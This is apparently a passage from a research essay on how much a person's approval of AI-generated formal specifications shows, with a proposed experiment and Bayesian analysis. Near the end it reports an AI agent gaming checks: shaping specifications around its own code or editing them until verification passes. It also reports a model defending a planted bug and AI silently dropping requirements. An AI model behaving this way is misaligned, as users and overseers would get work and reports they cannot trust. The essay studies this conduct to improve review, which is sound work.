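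Each participant would review half of the items without tools, with the specifications shown as images. For the other half, they could run the postcondition, use an AI assistant, and see a list of outputs that the postcondition accepts for any input they choose. If they chose [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] as input, the list for the weak postcondition would include both [1] and []. The researchers should vary between participants which tasks come with tools and which half comes first, much as Fakhoury and colleagues rotated their assistants.

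A reasonable size would be 240 programmers, each reviewing ten specifications in each of two sessions. Half would see eight correct specifications and four each of the over-restrictive, weak and vacuous kinds. Specifications based on a different reading would be classified by the fault they have for that person. The other half would see 17 correct specifications and one of each faulty kind, to test whether people become less careful when faults are rare.

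In the balanced group, each kind of fault would get 480 judgements, 240 of them with tools. If people approved half of the faulty specifications, 240 independent judgements would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The real margin would be wider because answers from the same person are related. The group with few faults would provide only 120 judgements for each kind of fault, enough to detect a large change but not a small one. At Kaufman and colleagues' rate of $12 per session, basic pay would total $5,760, though experienced specialists would cost more. A bonus that shrinks more for a false approval than for a false rejection would bring the incentives closer to those of real work.

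The main analysis would fit a mixed-effects model to people's decisions to approve specifications. If the model uses the z scale instead of log-odds, the difference between correct and weak specifications is the d' for weak ones, and each other kind of fault gets its own d'. The researchers would preregister two questions: whether d' is lower for weak specifications than for over-restrictive ones when people have no tools, and how much the tools raise each d'.

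Some of the material for the experiment already exists. Prasad and colleagues have published their study data and software that reproduces their interfaces, and Kaufman and colleagues have published their assertions and analysis scripts. The experiment would still use short functions and a fixed list of interpretations, so it could not show how people handle large systems or intentions that nobody had anticipated. If people missed most weak specifications when reading the formula but caught them when reading a list of accepted outputs, tool builders would have good reason to show reviewers the outputs.

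## How much does a person's approval show about what they wanted?

The best available figures on approval come from Kaufman and Murali, whose participants approved 73.9% of the correct assertions and 51.0% of the incorrect ones. We can use these rates to calculate how much a programmer's approval should raise confidence in a specification.

### What one approval is worth

A right assertion was 0.739 / 0.510 = 1.45 times as likely to win approval as a wrong one. This number is the likelihood ratio of an approval. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that a specification is right by this ratio:

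```
odds after approval = odds before approval * 1.45
```

If half of a model's specifications are right, the odds that a given one is right are 1 to 1 before review and 1.45 to 1 after an approval, which is a probability of 59%. A rejection multiplies the odds by 0.261 / 0.490 = 0.53.

| Right before review | Right among those approved | Right among those rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59% | 35% |
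| 80% | 85% | 68% |
| 95% | 96.5% | 91% |

In the bottom row, 50 of 1,000 specifications are wrong. The reviewer rejects about half of these, along with 248 of the 950 right ones. That may be acceptable if a rejection only prompts a second look. It is a poor result if an agent rewrites every rejected specification, because some of the 248 unnecessary rewrites will introduce new faults.

These calculations hold for over-restrictive assertions about small functions. They also assume that the ratio stays at 1.45 as specifications improve, which is doubtful. A team usually reaches 95% by running candidate specifications against tests, and tests remove the over-restrictive ones first. Most of the remaining faults are weak specifications, which Kaufman and Murali counted as right. If reviewers approve weak specifications as readily as strong ones, the ratio is 1 and approval gives no evidence that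 a specification is right. But people reviewing a specification of their own request know more about what they want than study participants reading a stranger's description, which could raise the ratio.

### Do more reviewers help?

If reviewers judge independently, their likelihood ratios multiply, so two approvals raise the probability that a specification is right from 50% to 68%. Reaching 95% would take eight approvals in a row, and only 9% of right specifications would get all eight.

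A majority vote helps less. At the same rates, a majority of five independent reviewers would approve 88% of the right assertions and 52% of the wrong ones, so their approval would raise a 50% chance that an assertion is right to only 63%. About half of reviewers approve an average wrong assertion, so adding reviewers doesn't make the majority any more likely to reject it.

Real reviewers also share mistakes. Nine in ten people approved the wrong postcondition for `common`, so two reviewers would both approve it about 81% of the time. Two independent reviewers would both approve an average wrong assertion 26% of the time. Averaged over the five functions with published results, one approval raises the chance that an assertion is correct from 50% to 56%, and a second raises it to 59%. A fully independent second approval would raise it to 63%. These estimates are rough, and the true gap between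 59% and 63% is probably smaller, because Kaufman and Murali picked these functions for their extreme results.

Agreement between people can also look like confirmation when they have made the same mistake. Prasad and colleagues asked 50 people to choose among four patterns for dates, all of them wrong, and 32 chose one. Two people drawn at random from those 32 would have chosen the same pattern 42% of the time, compared with 23% if the choices had been spread evenly.

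### What researchers expect of human confirmation

Lahiri argues that because only the user can say whether a specification is right, a tool should get as many correct specifications as possible from each question it asks. The tool should use tests and mutants to check what it can, then ask about the specifications that would prevent the most bugs, starting where candidate programs disagree. Lahiri notes that finding these disagreements takes a lot of computation for large pieces of code, because the tool has to generate many versions. TiCoder's results support the approach for tests. The support is weaker for postconditions, because the approach relies on the user's answer, which is weak evidence at a ratio of 1.45.

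Prasad and colleagues focus more on the questions a tool presents. They want human checking to be "meaningful", so that people judge something they can assess, and "moderate", so that they answer only a few questions that matter. Approving abstract text tends to be neither. People find the text hard to judge, get tired, want to finish, and end up giving what the researchers call "meaningless confirmation".

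They also argue that better models will not remove the need for human judgement, and that users need to express their intent independently, so that they can compare a generated program with it. Judging cases is one way to do this, but agreeing with a formula after reading it counts only if the reader already had an expectation.

Siu and colleagues argue that anyone who claims formal specifications are readable should have to show it, and they ask researchers to stop describing them as inherently interpretable. They find little support even for the narrower claim that trained people can validate systems by reading specifications. They suggest showing example runs alongside a specification, and offering several specifications and asking which is valid, because people are biased towards confirming a single one. In the study by Prasad and colleagues, people chose from a list of patterns and could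 answer that none was right, but they still did badly. Offering alternatives probably doesn't help much unless something also shows the reader where they differ.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) is mainly about AI systems that review code written by other AI systems. Without a separate specification, the reviewer can only compare the code with itself. If both models learned from similar data, they also tend to miss the same things, so a second model adds little. An executable specification avoids this circularity because it comes from outside the code.

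Zietsman planted one bug in each of five functions, each breaking a professional convention. Four AI reviewers then examined every function five times without seeing a specification. One bug swapped the reserve fuel times for jet and piston aircraft. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed it in all five runs and each time defended the swapped values as the official rule. All four reviewers missed a bug that broke a medical coding rule in all 20 runs. Prewritten test scenarios caught all five bugs, but Zietsman acknowledges that the person who wrote them already knew where the bugs were.

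If a model drafts the scenarios and a person just says yes to them, the only outside information is whatever the person added. Someone who doesn't know the fuel rule could easily approve a scenario with the swapped values. Zietsman accepts that an automatic pipeline will confirm the wrong thing if its specification is wrong, and recommends user testing and watching how people use the software.

Careful human reading can still catch errors that a proof misses. In the test problems of *AuXSpec*, each postcondition has a second, runnable version, and a proof shows that the two agree. Reviewers found nine of 14 specification errors by comparing the formal statements with the problem descriptions, without help from a proof. In all nine cases the proof of agreement had already succeeded, because the runnable version contained the same mistake. These reviewers were checking a published benchmark,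 though, and probably took more care than someone approving an agent's work between other tasks.

### Which faults come to light without a person?

The likelihood ratio of 1.45 describes how well people catch over-restrictive specifications, which running correct code would usually expose anyway. It doesn't cover weak specifications, which cause no failure, so a person would have to catch them.

Even a specification that is too strict can go unnoticed when an agent writes both the specification and the code, because the agent sees the failure first and can change either one until the failure disappears.

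An agent rewarded for finished proofs would also do best to base its specifications on the code and ignore the user's request. According to *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, GPT-5.5's specifications verified for 37% of correct programs when the model saw only the code, and for fewer when it also saw the English requirement.

In the same study, three models revised their specifications over several rounds with feedback from the verifier, with mixed results. On correct programs, the number of verified specifications rose from 277 to 364 out of 1,500. On wrong programs, GPT-5.5 produced the most faithful specifications after one round of revision, and some of them got worse in later rounds. A person who sees only the final version can't tell that an earlier one was closer to the request.

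Checks that fail to run can also go unnoticed. *Silent Success* (2026) describes a release gate for software that searches stored data for particular conditions. The gate was supposed to block a release if the software raised false alarms. Both false-alarm checks hit an error, and the pipeline recorded them as unavailable. The gate then counted no false alarms and passed the release in 48 seconds. It followed its rule, but nobody had specified what it should do when there were no results.

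Requirements can also disappear between versions. In the banking case study *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, the AI sometimes dropped tasks or sections without warning once a specification grew beyond a few pages. Someone who had approved an earlier version would have to notice that something was missing.

### Review volume and habituation

Kaufman and Murali's participants averaged 133.5 seconds per question. At that pace, reviewing 100 specifications takes 3.7 hours. In the pilot, people began to lose attention after ten specifications.

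Models have made specifications much faster to write. Zietsman cites a study at BMW in which a tool turned each work ticket into test scenarios in under five minutes, and practitioners often reported saving a full day of a developer's time per feature. Reading specifications has not sped up as much, so reviewers may face more of them than they can check properly.

Prasad and colleagues compare careless approval to doctors overriding drug safety warnings and security analysts developing alert fatigue, citing research on both. The comparison is plausible, because people who see many unimportant warnings learn to click past them, and reviewers who see many good specifications may learn to approve them carelessly. But alerts interrupt people who have already decided what to do, while people reviewing a specification are still making the decision. Apparently nobody has followed programmers who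 approve specifications over weeks or months, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Suppose habituation gradually leads a reviewer to approve 95% of the right specifications and 90% of the wrong ones. If 95% of the specifications are right, approval raises the probability that a given one is right only from 95% to 95.3%. The reviewer would rarely reject a right specification, and so would seem easier to work with, but their approval would carry almost no information.

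One remedy is to review fewer but more powerful statements. Lahiri suggests class invariants, conditions that always hold for a whole data structure, and says one well-chosen invariant can replace hundreds of function specifications. In the banking case study, the rule that transfers neither create nor destroy money carried over unchanged when the author added scheduled transfers. But a mistake in such a statement affects everything that depends on it.

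Another is to direct the reviewer's attention. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates generated Python into structured English using mostly fixed rules. A language model compares the English with the request and highlights lines that may not match. For each highlighted line, the user accepts a suggested change, keeps the line or comments on it. The system then checks the code against the description the user approved.

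Two experienced programmers examined about 200 bugs from each of two models to find out which ones people could catch by reading the English description. They judged that 82% to 83% were visible there. For most of these, the faulty line and a few lines around it were enough to show the bug. Between 44% and 47% of the visible bugs arose because the request had left something open. The programmers also had the failing tests and error messages, so ordinary users would probably notice fewer bugs.

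With the full system, the share of tasks solved rose from 29–73% to 65–94%, depending on the model and benchmark. Highlighting saves reviewers from reading everything, but it makes them depend on the model that chooses the lines. If that model misreads the request in the same way as the one that wrote the code, it may not highlight the line that matters.

### What a system should record when someone says yes

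One approval is far too little evidence for a system to mark a specification as "confirmed intent". If 80% of specifications are right before review and the rates above apply, about 15 of every 100 approved specifications are wrong. If nobody inspects the generated code, the programs built from those 15 will pass every check but do the wrong thing.

An approval record would be more useful if it included the exact version the person judged, the inputs and outputs they saw, and the alternatives they turned down. TiCoder's users keep the tests they approve and can use them to check later versions of the code. If a user rewrites a request in PICK, the tool applies the earlier judgements to the new candidates. These judgements stay useful when a specification changes. Approval of a contract's text does not carry over in the same way, so someone should review at least the changed and deleted parts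 after each edit.

The system also must not count a missing answer as a yes. PICK ignores "unsure" votes when it eliminates candidates. A workflow that approves a specification because nobody objected in time would have the same flaw as the release gate.

A team could estimate its own likelihood ratio by mixing specifications with known faults, including some that are too weak, into the normal review queue. With fifty of these, the team could estimate the false approval rate only to within about 14 percentage points, but that would be enough to identify a reviewer who approves nearly everything. The team would need to remove the planted specifications before any agent used them.

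An approval should also remain open to revision after release. If a user complains that a program drops duplicate records, and the approved specification requires this, the complaint is evidence that the approval was a mistake. A system that treats the approval as final would file the complaint as a feature request.
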